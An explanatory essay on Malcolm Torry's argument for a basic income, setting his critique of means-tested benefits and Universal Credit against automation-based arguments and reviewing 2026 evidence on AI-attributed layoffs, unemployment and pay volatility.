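# Malcolm Torry on automation, AI and the case for a basic income

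## What does Malcolm Torry mean by a basic income, and what is the automation argument?

A basic income is a regular payment that a state makes to every individual, with no income test or work requirement. People have debated the idea on and off for about two centuries, and interest has grown quickly since around 2014. Many current advocates argue that machines, and now artificial intelligence, will take over so much work that people will need an income from somewhere other than a job.

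Malcolm Torry, a British social policy researcher and Anglican priest, has worked on basic income for about forty years. His case for it starts from the insecurity of people's earnings and the faults of means-tested benefits, and does not rest on that forecast. The amount of a means-tested benefit depends on the income, savings and make-up of the claimant's household.

### From a benefits counter to *Unconditional*

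From 1976 to 1978, Torry administered means-tested benefits on the public counter of the Supplementary Benefit office in Brixton, south London. In *Basic Income*, he remembers means testing as "a degrading experience for both the staff and the claimants". Any change in a household's work, income or relationships could mean recalculating its benefit. In *Policy Briefing* (2014), Torry recalls that some claimants reported every small change, some reported nothing because they knew the office was too stretched to find out, and others reported only what seemed important to them. Those who did report changes wanted to know whether the office would recalculate quickly enough to keep them from being left without an income. Torry could only tell them that the staff would do their best.

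In 1982 Torry, by then a priest at Elephant and Castle, attended a government summer school on social security where basic income came up as a serious alternative. That same year Brandon Rhys Williams, a Conservative politician, presented a plan for paying everyone an unconditional income to a committee of MPs. The resulting interest led to the Basic Income Research Group, which Torry's *The Role of Research in the Basic Income Debate in the UK* (2020) dates to 1984. Torry counts himself among the founders, though a tribute from the group's successor, the Citizen's Basic Income Trust, says he joined in 1985 and was Secretary from 1987 to 1993. He was Director from 2001 to 2020, at first for half a day a week alongside parish work. From 2016 to 2024 he was also General Manager and then Treasurer of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), the international association of researchers and advocates.

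Torry published most of the books after 2012. *Money for Everyone* (2013) was a general introduction. *Why We Need a Citizen's Basic Income* (2018) explains that when the publisher asked for a new edition, Torry found that the whole book needed rewriting because the debate had changed, although the figures for a workable scheme had barely moved. Between these two books he published *The Feasibility of Citizen's Income* (2016). He then edited *The Palgrave International Handbook of Basic Income* (2019), which has more than fifty authors, and wrote a history of the idea (2021). *Unconditional* (2024) widens the subject from incomes to healthcare, education and social policy as a whole. Rataj (2025), who reviewed it, says it is the last social policy book that Torry planned to write.

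### The definition

Torry has used several names for the same thing, among them Citizen's Income and Citizen's Basic Income. He long preferred the first because "basic" can sound disparaging in British English. The definition has changed much less than the name. The Citizen's Basic Income Trust breaks it down into features, of which four do most of the work:

- Unconditional: everyone of the same age receives the same amount, whatever their employment, family, housing costs or contribution to society.
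- Automatic: the payment goes out every week or every month as a matter of course.
- Non-withdrawable: the amount stays the same when the recipient's earnings or wealth rise.
- Individual: each person receives it in their own right, so moving in with a partner, or leaving one, makes no difference to it.

Recipients would still have to be legally resident in the country, normally for some minimum period. The amount could also depend on age, and most schemes would pay children less than working-age adults. In *Citizen's Basic Income*, Torry allows this exception because nobody can influence their own age, and an office that has a correct date of birth doesn't need to investigate further. He concedes that "non-withdrawable" is strictly redundant, since an unconditional payment could not shrink with earnings, but he keeps the word for emphasis.

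This definition doesn't specify an amount. Torry distinguishes a basic income from a basic income *scheme*, which sets the rate for each age group and the way the payments are funded. In *Some Lessons from the Recent UK Debate about Universal Basic Income*, Torry (2018) uses this distinction against Bo Rothstein, who had defined basic income as enough to free every citizen from needing a paid job. Rothstein put the figure at £800 a month and assumed that means-tested programmes would be abolished. Torry agreed that such a scheme would be unaffordable and would discourage work, but replied that Rothstein had refuted only one scheme and that others were available. Supporters may also mean very different sums by "basic income", depending on whether they want it to replace wages or to steady them.

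Torry also distinguishes a basic income from a minimum income guarantee, under which the state tops up a household's earnings to a set level. The top-up shrinks when earnings rise and grows when they fall, so an employer who cuts wages can expect the state to make up some of the difference. A basic income would not change, so the worker would bear the whole cut.

### Means tests and the marginal deduction rate

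Universal Credit is the UK's main means-tested benefit for people of working age, both in and out of work. In August 2025 about 6.3 million families received it, or 22 per cent of all working-age families, according to *Universal credit review* (Waters 2026), a report for the Institute for Fiscal Studies. Families receive less as they earn more. The marginal deduction rate is the share of each extra pound earned that a worker loses to tax and reduced benefits.

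Waters gives a typical case in which a claimant who earns an extra £100 loses £55 of Universal Credit and £9 of council tax support, a separate means-tested reduction in the local property tax.

£100 − £55 − £9 = £36

The claimant keeps £36, so the deduction rate from benefits alone is 64 per cent. Someone who also pays income tax and National Insurance (the UK's social insurance contribution) on the extra earnings keeps less. Some councils set their support by income band, so a small pay rise that moves a claimant into a higher band can leave them worse off.

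A basic income would not add to the deduction rate, because it does not fall as earnings rise. Whether it would lower the rate depends on the household. A family whose basic incomes took it off means-tested benefits altogether would lose only tax from each extra pound, but a family still claiming Universal Credit would go on losing benefit as it earned more. Torry's claim about incentives therefore applies mainly to families that leave means-tested benefits, and its importance depends on how many families a given scheme would take off those benefits.

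### Why Child Benefit is the model

Britain already has a payment close to what Torry wants. Child Benefit goes to families with children at a flat weekly rate, provisionally £27.05 for the eldest child and £17.90 for each other child in 2026–27, according to the government's page *Child Benefit, Guardian's Allowance and tax credits*. The parents' work and relationships do not affect the amount. At the Brixton office it was the favourite benefit of both claimants and staff. Torry remembers it as simple, free of stigma and almost free of error and fraud. He thinks its most important quality may have been that it kept arriving when a family reported a change and its other benefits stopped while officials recalculated them. In Jacobsen's 2025 interview, *Dr. Malcolm Torry on Basic Income*, he recalled that the staff could not understand why more of the system did not work the same way.

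This is testimony from one office nearly fifty years ago, as Torry acknowledges, and he wrote that he could "only imagine" the benefit was still popular in 2014. The payment has also moved away from the pure form. If either parent's income exceeds £60,000, the tax system claws back 1 per cent of the benefit for every £200 above that threshold, and all of it at £80,000, according to Tax Confident, a government information site. A family with two children receives about £2,337 a year at the 2026–27 rates, and losing that over a £20,000 stretch of income adds roughly 12 pence in the pound to the higher earner's marginal deduction rate. In Torry's reading, ministers set out in 2010 to means-test Child Benefit, found that they could not, and raised the tax of better-off parents instead. On that account the payment itself remains unconditional, though for a parent earning £70,000 the effect on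 the family budget is much the same as a means test. The charge does not affect the low-income families Torry has in mind.

### Alongside other benefits and public services

Torry is highly critical of means testing but would keep it. In June 2020 he told a parliamentary committee that a system made up only of a basic income would be "neither feasible nor appropriate". *Written evidence from Dr Malcolm Torry* recommends a basic income that runs alongside means-tested benefits and contributory benefits, which depend on a person's record of National Insurance payments. The main reason is that he considers only a small basic income affordable, and his own modelling found that abolishing means-tested benefits to pay for it would leave some poor households worse off. Under his scheme, officials would count a household's basic incomes as part of its means and reduce its means-tested benefits accordingly.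 Some households would then no longer qualify for those benefits, and others would come close to that point. Payments for housing and for the extra costs of disability would continue. The Citizen's Basic Income Trust expects means testing to "slowly wither away" if the basic income grows, which would require new sources of revenue.

Torry would keep public services alongside a basic income. In 2014 he named the National Health Service (NHS) next to Child Benefit as a model, since a legal resident who sees a doctor or goes into hospital pays nothing and faces no means test. He has since distinguished the NHS more sharply from a basic income. Everyone receives the same amount of basic income, whereas the NHS gives everyone access to as much treatment as they need, which for a healthy person may be none. Torry told Jacobsen that healthcare rests on "unconditional access, not unconditional provision".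 The state therefore cannot close hospitals and hand out the savings as equal payments, because a sum that was ample for someone who needs almost no treatment would never cover someone who needs years of intensive treatment. Torry was arguing against proposals, mainly American, to replace parts of the welfare state with a basic income.

### The automation argument

The argument that Torry declines to rely on runs as follows:

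1. Technology removes jobs faster than it creates them.
2. As a result, wages stop supporting most people.
3. Most people's income must therefore come from somewhere other than wages.
4. A basic income is the best such source.

Conclusion: governments should introduce a basic income.

Martin Ford, an American futurist, gave a well-known version of the argument in *As artificial intelligence and robotics advance* (2023), a chapter first published in 2018. He argues that a large share of jobs are at some level routine, including many that require a degree, and that software that can land an aircraft or beat nearly anyone at Go will in time match people at such tasks. He also gives the standard objection that farming once employed a large part of the American workforce and now employs about 2 per cent, yet other industries absorbed the workers and average wages rose. Economists call the belief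 that technology brings lasting mass unemployment the Luddite fallacy, so anyone who asserts premise 1 has to explain why AI will differ from earlier machinery such as the tractor.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has offered such an explanation. Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, but Fortune quoted him in early 2026 as calling AI "a general labor substitute for humans". If that is right, machines may be able to do the new jobs too. Amodei is more guarded about basic income. In an essay quoted by Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, he makes long-term income support conditional on AI displacing many workers and permanently reducing the demand for labour. In that case, he expects a "significant fraction of the labor force" to need support, and he names a universal basic income as one possible way to provide it,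 funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, sets no such condition. He predicts that work will be optional within twenty years, perhaps within ten, and that everyone will have a "universal high income". Torry's definition sets no amount, so Musk's payment could count as a basic income if it went to each individual unconditionally.

The step from premise 2 to premise 3 has both a moral and an economic side. People without wages need something to live on, and businesses need customers. In remarks reported by Mureithi (2026) in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Ford argues that if jobs no longer give consumers purchasing power, something else must, or demand will fail even while output grows.

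A person can accept the other three premises and still reject premise 4, which is a comparison. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, long favoured cash payments, but by May 2026 he had concluded that fixed payments alone would not be enough. He now proposes giving citizens a stake in AI-driven wealth through public wealth funds or a share of computing power.

Torry stops agreeing with the argument at premise 1, earlier than Altman does. He has summarised the worry fairly, including the fear that technology will destroy more jobs than it creates, but added that no one can accurately predict the employment market. When Jacobsen asked how basic income becomes more relevant as machines replace large numbers of workers, Torry did not assume that they would. He replied that some jobs will go, others will change and new ones will appear. He forecast only turbulence, saying that "nobody can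 predict exactly how everything will balance out".

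## Why does Torry decline to rest the case on predicted job losses?

Torry's reply to predictions of mass unemployment has hardly changed in ten years. He accepts that the predictions may be right, but doesn't think the case for a basic income should depend on them.

### "We don't know", from 2016 to 2025

In *State handouts for everyone?*, published by the Irish news site TheJournal.ie in 2016, Torry wrote that "we don't know the future shape of employment". He reported hearing "confident predictions" that automation will destroy jobs, and equally confident ones that little will change because each wave of automation also creates jobs. The article's headline included the words "Computerisation and automation will destroy vast numbers of jobs", which were taken from his sentence describing other people's views. A summary under the headline described a future in which robots take over our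 jobs and states have to pay citizens a basic income.

Torry uses his own family to show that employment keeps changing. His grandfather worked for one engineering firm from school to retirement, and his father had a handful of public-sector jobs. By about thirty, his children had already done self-employed, agency, part-time and full-time work, sometimes more than one of these at once. But Torry doesn't think the past tells us how employment will change next. He lists globalisation, climate change and finite resources alongside automation as unknowns. Most tax and benefit systems assume a particular kind of employment market, and he recommends basic income as the only system that "makes no assumptions at all".

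The Citizen’s Basic Income Trust went through the evidence in an article from about 2018, when Torry was its director. The article has no named author, so it is safest to treat it as the Trust's view. On the side of a jobless world it cites Scott Santens, a basic income advocate who dates the change to 1990, when routine jobs stopped growing in number while other kinds continued to increase. It also gives two sets of figures:

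- A report from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by about 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 per cent. In a town of 10,000 people, that would mean 18 to 34 fewer people with jobs.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put 14 per cent of jobs across thirty-two countries at high risk of automation. It thought that a further 32 per cent might change significantly.

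Both pieces of evidence date from about 2018, before the current generation of AI. For the opposing view, the Trust cites the economist Barry Eichengreen, who expects technology to transform jobs more than it threatens them. Software already searches for legal precedents more efficiently than a junior lawyer, but someone going through a messy divorce still needs an attorney who understands them well enough to advise whether to negotiate, mediate or go to court.

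The Citizen's Basic Income Trust concludes that nobody knows what employment will look like, except that working patterns will probably be more varied and fragmented than they are now. It regards that fragmentation as a strong argument for a basic income, but says that "we should hesitate" over the automation argument. A later article by the Trust, written during the coronavirus pandemic, still calls the balance between jobs created and destroyed "hotly contested". It contrasts a Deloitte study of 140 years of British census data, which describes technology as a creator of jobs, with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's claim that since 2000 technology has destroyed jobs faster than it has created them.

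Automation seems to play a similarly small part in Torry's books. Mike Danson, who reviewed *Why We Need a Citizen's Basic Income* for the Citizen's Basic Income Trust, thought its strength was its analysis of the failings of the benefits system and the inequities of the labour market. Torry described the book's contents at some length in *LSE Festival Beveridge 2.0 Preview* (2018) without mentioning automation. The chapter *Employment market effects of a Basic Income* (2023), in *A Research Agenda for Basic Income*, describes how employment markets are changing, as background to a list of future research.

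When Torry discussed AI with Jacobsen in 2025, he gave the example of steam trains. They put many horses out of work, he said, so the horses' owners lost their livelihoods and the people who cleaned up after the horses lost their jobs, but railway jobs "exploded" at the same time. His modern example was his youngest son, who researches AI and software for climate modelling, a job that Torry said did not exist fifteen years earlier.

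### What happens to a policy when its forecast fails

Suppose a government introduces a basic income because it expects half of all jobs to disappear. If the jobs are still there ten years later, the government has lost its reason for the policy. Even before then, opponents can ask it to hold off until the losses appear in the unemployment figures. One much-quoted paper of 2013 put 47 per cent of American jobs at risk from automation. Many people misread this as meaning that those jobs were about to go, and American unemployment is now about 4 per cent.

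In his 2020 evidence to Parliament, Torry points out that Britain's post-war benefits system assumed full employment for men and a single male wage that would support a household. The system has outlasted those assumptions. A case for a basic income that starts from uncertainty about the future of work is less exposed to this problem. People need an income that doesn't depend on having a job if jobs vanish, and support between jobs if jobs merely change.

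This reasoning is mostly sound but slightly overstated. A basic income still depends on assumptions about funding. If the money comes from taxes on wages, enough people must go on earning them. Uncertainty alone is also not a sufficient reason to choose a basic income over other policies. Its advocates still have to show that it does tolerably well in the futures they can't rule out, and better than the alternatives. The Trust's expectation of more fragmented employment is also a forecast, though it continues an observable trend.

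Others have reached Torry's position from different starting points. Green (2021), in *Trends in the Labour Market and Their Implications for a Basic Income*, finds that jobs became more precarious in the 1980s and early 1990s, long before anyone worried about AI. Green concludes that it is useful to ask whether a basic income suits these old and persistent problems, rather than a jobless future. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *Detaching the case for a basic income from post scarcity nonsense* calls the fully automated economy "somewhat fantastical". In *DWP’s preparations for changes in the world of work* (2021), the parliamentary committee that took Torry's evidence also thought it "impossible to make exact predictions" about work.

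Predicted job losses nonetheless attract political support for a basic income that uncertainty about jobs does not. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a British minister, Jason Stockwood, called in early 2026 for a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI. An advocate who follows Torry has to turn down such support, or at least accept it with a caveat.

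### Doubting the forecast and denying it

Torry doubts that employment will collapse permanently, but he does not rule it out. Even someone who gives such a collapse one chance in five may want to prepare for it. Some critics of the automation argument deny that it will happen, and so see nothing to prepare for. The legal scholar Ewan McGaughey, for example, writes on LSE Blogs that credible evidence for future technological unemployment "does not exist".

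The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt has made the most developed case for denial. Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, argues that firms in a competitive market use automation to make more things rather than to employ fewer people. Her example is a shoe factory with 100 workers who together make 2,000 pairs a day. The owner can buy robots that do half the work on each shoe, and has three options:

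- Keep all the workers, halve their hours at the same pay, and still make 2,000 pairs.
- Dismiss 50 workers and still make 2,000 pairs.
- Keep all the workers on full shifts and make 4,000 pairs.

Profit = (sale price − production cost) × number of pairs

Shorter hours at full pay cost the owner twice as much in wages as dismissing half the workers, for the same output. Nieswandt assumes that the margin on each pair is the same whether the owner dismisses half the workers or keeps everyone on and doubles the output. Doubling the output therefore doubles the profit, so the owner keeps everyone on. History seems to support her argument. American workers became about five times as productive between 1947 and 2012, yet most employees still report working forty hours a week or more.

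The example works only if the factory can sell 4,000 pairs and people must still do part of the work. Nieswandt concedes that in a saturated market the owner would prefer dismissals. In her factory, a worker spends six minutes finishing each shoe while a robot stitches the next one, so each extra robot creates work for another worker. If robots could also finish the shoes, and did it more cheaply, the owner could make 4,000 pairs with no workers.

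Nieswandt anticipates the objection that AI might be versatile enough to take over newly created professions as well as old ones. She calls the idea speculative, relying on what she took to be a consensus among researchers in 2019 that neural networks would remain limited to narrow and highly repetitive tasks. That part of her argument is now out of date. In June 2026 BIEN (2026) published an opinion article, *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income*, which cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude accounts for more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The article also cites Anthropic's finding that in about 49 per cent of jobs people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36 per cent in early 2025.

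Her fallback argument is that a basic income would make no sense even if machines could do everything. The owners of the robots would have to fund the payments their former workers used to buy the robots' products, so they might as well give the products away. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a basic income would rescue the owners' profits, but it doesn't answer the moral argument, which holds whether or not the owners gain.

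In practice, Nieswandt and Torry agree that technology is no reason to introduce a basic income, and Nieswandt leaves room for other reasons. But lasting mass unemployment would prove her wrong, while it would show only that Torry had been cautious.

### Do steam trains tell us anything about AI?

The steam-train example has the same weakness as the shoe factory. Railways created jobs for people because a locomotive could not drive itself, lay its own track or sell tickets. But demand for the horses in Torry's example did not recover. Their owners could find other work, while the horses were useful mainly for their strength, which engines eventually provided more cheaply nearly everywhere. Whether human workers fare more like the owners or the horses depends on how much they can do that AI can't do as well for less money. If Amodei is right that AI can substitute for labour in general, earlier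 inventions are a poor guide to how workers will fare.

His son's job is evidence for both sides. It is new, and AI helped to create it, as Torry says. But part of the job is developing software, which AI now does on a large scale. According to the June article, engineers at Anthropic ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. So far that looks like Nieswandt's third option, in which the same kind of worker produces far more. It will continue to look that way as long as the company wants more code and needs people to direct the work.

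People may also keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them, as in Eichengreen's example of the divorce lawyer. Nobody knows how many jobs are like that. The steam train example therefore gives little reason to hope that new jobs will make up for lost ones, but Torry concluded only that we can't predict the balance. The objection doesn't contradict that conclusion, though it does make the bad outcomes harder to dismiss.

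### Layoffs, hiring and unemployment up to December 2026

The best-known count of layoffs blamed on AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts employers announce and records their stated reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the firm's November totals, and a Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), gives the counts for cuts attributed to AI. The May figures come from the June article.

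| Period in 2026 | Announced US job cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The October count is an estimate, based on the report that November's count was more than sixteen times as high. The AI total for the year is 160 per cent higher than a year earlier, while announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 per cent. The AI total is fewer than one in a thousand of the country's more than 150 million payroll jobs.

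The monthly figures vary so much that little can be concluded from a single month. Employers blamed AI for nearly 39,000 job cuts in May, but for an average of fewer than 7,000 a month between June and October. November's rise may mean more because of the kinds of employers involved. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm says that consumer goods makers and insurers are now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

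These counts could be too high or too low. An employer may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support the explanation. But a count of dismissals also misses jobs that employers decided not to create.

Unemployment figures don't show a collapse in employment. American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). It had been 4.3 per cent in May. The rate can fall when hiring is weak if people stop looking for work, so one month's fall doesn't prove the market is healthy, but these figures are hard to reconcile with mass technological unemployment.

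Young workers are the most likely exception. Anthropic's labour-market research, as the June article reports it, found no clear effect on unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but it found tentative evidence that people aged 22 to 25 are entering those occupations at lower rates. CFi.CN also mentions several studies that find no mass unemployment so far, and says early-career employees are more affected. A graduate who never gets a first job in law or software may take a worse job elsewhere and never appear in the unemployment figures.

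All of this evidence is American, while Torry writes mainly about Britain, where employment law and benefits differ. "We do not know" still seems right about where employment will settle in the long run, but it describes the present less well, because there are now some signs of where the disruption is starting.

### "Caution is not denial"

The June 2026 article puts this point to Torry's side of the debate. It appeared on the website of BIEN, the network Torry had helped to run until 2024. BIEN does not name the author, and warns on its *Opinion* page that such posts don't necessarily represent its views. The author accepts that basic income never needed a prediction that paid work would vanish, and agrees that the old caution was right, but argues that "caution is not denial" and that refusing to update at some point becomes a kind of hype in the opposite direction.

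For Torry, the question is whether AI is reorganising work faster than welfare states can respond, and he thinks it increasingly is. AI may harm people before they lose a job, through fewer openings for beginners, lower freelance rates or shorter hours. Unemployment insurance would miss much of this, because it pays people only after a job has ended. If there were a fund for the victims of AI, officials would have to decide who counts as one. Two American nonprofits have planned a small scheme of this type, paying $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. Torry objects that at a larger scale officials would spend years arguing over proof, whereas a universal payment reaches people whatever the cause of their loss.

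Torry could accept nearly all of that, because it is an argument from uncertainty, and a wider range of possible futures strengthens his own 2016 argument. He could also fairly reply that relying on the news is risky. The article's first piece of evidence was May's record for AI layoffs, but there were far fewer in the next five months, which would have weakened a case built entirely on May. The author did not build such a case, and noted at the time that unemployment was steady.

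They differ more over funding. The author wants a public fund with a stake in AI companies to pay everyone a dividend. The size of that dividend would depend on how profitable AI turns out to be, so the funding would still rely on a forecast. Torry assumed in 2018 that no new public money would be available and that a feasible scheme would have to rearrange existing taxes and benefits. His proposal would therefore not suffer if AI profits were disappointing, but it also gives the public no particular share in them if they are very large.

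Torry is less clear about how his view should change with the evidence. He said much the same about employment in 2025 as in 2016, and he has not said what would lead him to treat large job losses as likely rather than possible. Governments can act on a risk without a confident forecast, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (Parr, 2022) develops this approach for technological unemployment, starting from people's own attitudes to the risk. But insurance requires at least a rough estimate of the odds, because they help determine how much cover is worth buying. "We do not know" can justify having a basic income in place beforehand, but it can't determine how large the payment should be or how quickly a government should introduce it.

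## Why does Torry put insecure and fluctuating earnings first?

Torry starts from a problem that people with jobs already have, so he does not need to predict how many jobs there will be. Whenever their pay or household changes, somebody has to recalculate their means-tested benefits. He made this argument most fully in the 2014 policy briefing that also contains his memories of the Brixton benefits office.

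### From a change of hours to a debt

Torry begins with how people worked in 2014. Between 1.4 and 2.7 million British employees had zero-hours contracts, under which the employer need not offer any work. About a quarter of jobs were part-time, and one worker in ten had more than one job. Home life also changed often, with fathers moving out and back in and childcare costs changing in the school holidays. Torry borrows the economist Guy Standing's word "precariat" for people in precarious employment, meaning work whose hours, pay or duration they can't count on.

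Torry lists twenty-one changes that claimants of tax credits, then a means-tested benefit for families and low-paid workers, had to report to the tax authority. They included working hours rising to 30 a week, childcare costs moving by £10 a week, a partner moving in, and a child over sixteen joining an approved careers service. Any of these changes could alter what a household was due.

Each report could set off a recalculation, and Torry traces much of the harm to these recalculations. Payments might stop while officials worked out the new amount, and a mistake could leave the family short of money or with an overpayment that became a debt. A claimant who reported nothing avoided the interruption but risked a debt or a fraud charge, so people at the Brixton counter took a risk whether they reported everything or nothing.

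Torry then adds sanctions, cuts to benefit for breaking the rules on looking for work. He had seen claimants sanctioned for small breaches, after which some councils stopped their Housing Benefit too. An unconditional payment involves none of this. Parents receiving Child Benefit, for example, generally had to report only a new address or a move abroad until the child turned sixteen.

Sanctions are the weakest part of this argument because they come from work requirements, which a government could abolish while keeping the means test. The rest of the argument applies to any payment that depends on a household's income, because officials must either recalculate the payment when that income changes or pay the wrong amount.

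### What automatic earnings data changed

The list that Torry printed is now out of date. Tax credits ended on 5 April 2025, according to Working Families' *Universal Credit*, and Universal Credit has replaced them. Most employers now report wages directly, so an employee whose hours change usually has nothing to declare. The government's guide, *Universal Credit*, says that if higher wages stop a claimant's payments and the wages then fall within six months, the payments restart automatically. Self-employed people still report their own earnings, and all claimants must still report a new partner or baby.

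One of Standing's complaints, in the *Foreword* to Torry's 2018 book, is about "precarity traps", in which people lose more than they gain by taking a short-term job. This problem has been at least partly addressed, because a claimant who takes a three-month job no longer has to make a fresh claim when it ends. Claimants who have been off the benefit for more than six months still do, and new claimants wait five weeks for their first payment.

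But Universal Credit also made recalculation routine. A tax credit award generally stayed the same for a year, and officials settled any difference at the end. Griffiths and Wood (2024) explain in *Coping and hoping* that Universal Credit is designed to go up and down every month. The computer adds up the wages that arrive in each monthly "assessment period", which starts on the day of the month when the person first claimed.

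This can make a steady wage look unsteady. Someone paid every four weeks will receive two pay packets in one assessment period about once a year, and the system treats this as a doubling of earnings. Citizens Advice's *A better fit* (2025) describes a couple with one child, both on four-weekly pay, whose award was about to fall from £900 to £100 although neither had worked extra hours. An adviser at the charity helped them get food from a food bank.

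### Two months on Universal Credit

The rules also treat people differently according to when they earn their money. Universal Credit falls by 55p for every £1 of take-home pay. Claimants who have children, or a health condition or disability that limits their work, get a work allowance, which lets them earn £427 a month before the reduction starts if they get help with housing costs, or £710 if they don't.

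Award = maximum award − 55% × (earnings − work allowance)

The award stays at its maximum while earnings are below the allowance, and it can't fall below zero. The table illustrates the formula with round figures.

| Claimant | Earnings in months 1 and 2 | Universal Credit in months 1 and 2 | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum £1,000, allowance £400 | £400, £400 | £1,000, £1,000 | £2,800 |
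| Maximum £1,000, allowance £400 | £0, £800 | £1,000, £780 | £2,580 |
| Maximum £400, no allowance | £800, £800 | £0, £0 | £1,600 |
| Maximum £400, no allowance | £0, £1,600 | £400, £0 | £2,000 |

In the first pair, both people earn £800 over the two months, but the one with irregular pay ends up £220 worse off. That claimant earns nothing in the first month, so can't use that month's allowance, and can't carry it over to the second. With the real allowance of £427, the loss would be about £205. Citizens Advice gives a similar case using the 2025–26 rates, in which a parent who earns £610 and then £210 ends up almost £110 worse off than one who earns £410 in both months.

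In the second pair, irregular pay is an advantage. Someone who earns £800 every month earns too much to receive anything, while someone who earns nothing and then £1,600 receives the full award for the month without earnings. The £400 maximum is realistic for a single person with no housing support, since the Child Poverty Action Group's *Universal credit rates* (2026) gives £424.90 for those aged 25 or over. Some rules carry very high earnings into the following month, but they applied only to swings of £2,500 or more when the consultancy Policy in Practice described them to a parliamentary inquiry.

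Universal Credit compensates for low earnings month by month. Whether a person with irregular work gains or loses over the year depends on their allowance and on how much their pay varies.

A basic income would stay the same whatever the pattern of earnings. If everyone received £300 a month, a person who earned £400 twice and a person who earned nothing and then £800 would both have £1,400 after two months. But the second person would have only the guaranteed £300 in the first month. The basic income wouldn't rise to make up for the missing wages, whereas Universal Credit would rise to its maximum. Andrew Harrop and Cameron Tait make this point in the Fabian Society's *Universal basic income and the future of work*, where they judge that Universal Credit protects people better when their earnings fall.

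Universal Credit provides that cushion only if it arrives in time. Suppose the claimant with the £1,000 maximum earns £800 and nothing in alternate months. If each award arrives soon after the wages it relates to, the claimant has £1,580 in a good month and £1,000 in a bad one, a gap of £580. If it arrives almost a month later, the larger award comes with the next good wage and the smaller one comes when there is no wage. The claimant then has £1,800 and £780, a gap of £1,020. With a basic income the gap would always be £800. Universal Credit can therefore make a person's income more or less steady, depending on the day they claimed.

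Torry's scheme would leave some people in this system. Suppose the first family in the table received £300 in basic income and officials deducted all of it from their Universal Credit. Their maximum award would fall to £700, and their total benefit income would be unchanged. They would still face a monthly recalculation, and irregular pay would still cost them £220. They would gain only the certainty that £300 would arrive whatever their employer reported, even if they were sanctioned.

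### How claimants with irregular pay manage

Griffiths and Wood followed 42 working households on Universal Credit for up to thirteen months in 2022 and 2023, collecting their monthly statements and interviewing them repeatedly. They had enough data to track 37 in detail, and 26 of these had erratic or falling incomes. In 22, earnings changed by an average of £200 or more from one month to the next. In 20, the Universal Credit payment changed by £400 or more between two months at least once.

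A bonus or a backdated pay rise could reduce a family's next Universal Credit award to nothing, and by then the family had often spent the money. Changes in hours could take two months to affect the award, so low pay sometimes coincided with a low award. Few families could save enough in good months to cover these shortfalls, and two-thirds of the participants ran out of money before the month ended.

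These results support several steps in the chain Torry described in 2014. Employers sent in wrong or late figures, and claimants who suspected a mistake often gave up trying to correct it. More than three-quarters of those studied had money taken from their award for debts, though these included rent arrears and loans as well as past overpayments. Sanctions affected only two families. Child Benefit had a steadying effect in the households that received it, as Torry would expect, but the effect was small because the benefit is small.

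The participants were volunteers in a qualitative study, and 36 of the 42 were women, so the proportions may not hold for claimants in general. Their incomes were also generally low as well as unsteady. The average income of 32 of the 37 households fell below the Minimum Income Standard, a measure of what people need for a socially acceptable standard of living. The few households above it could generally manage the bad months. A steadier income would have helped most of these families, but a higher income might have helped them more.

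### Is British work becoming less secure?

Torry wrote in 2014 that the number of changes in people's circumstances was "high and rising". There is good evidence that it is high. *Unstable Pay* (Brewer, Cominetti and Jenkins, 2025) used payroll records for more than 250,000 people between 2014 and 2019. Among those in work throughout a year, only 26 per cent had stable pay, meaning that every month's earnings were within 10 per cent of their average. Another 14 per cent, or 2.7 million people, had erratic pay, meaning that their earnings were at least 25 per cent above or below their average in at least four months.

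Erratic pay was most common among the lowest-paid tenth, at 30 per cent, but it also affected 18 per cent of the highest-paid tenth, many of whom receive large annual bonuses. Varying pay is therefore a poor measure of precarity by itself. It affects both a banker with an unpredictable bonus and a cleaner whose shifts change from week to week, but only the cleaner is likely to miss a rent payment because of it.

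The evidence that insecurity is rising is much weaker. The share of workers who had lost a job involuntarily in the previous three months fell from 0.8 per cent in the late 1990s to 0.4 per cent just before the pandemic. Temporary contracts fell from almost 8 per cent of employee jobs in 1998 to 5 per cent in 2024. People also change jobs less often than they did in 2000. For those who stay in work, Brewer and colleagues found essentially no change in year-to-year earnings volatility over 25 years.

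Zero-hours contracts are the main exception. The Work Foundation's *Still in limbo*, published on 4 December 2026, reports that 1.25 million people are on them in their main job, up 9 per cent in two years and up from about 900,000 in 2017. Some of the earlier rise happened because more people learned what a zero-hours contract was and so reported having one, but that is less likely to explain the recent growth. Torry's higher figures for 2014 must come from a different way of counting, since 1.25 million is a record for the official survey.

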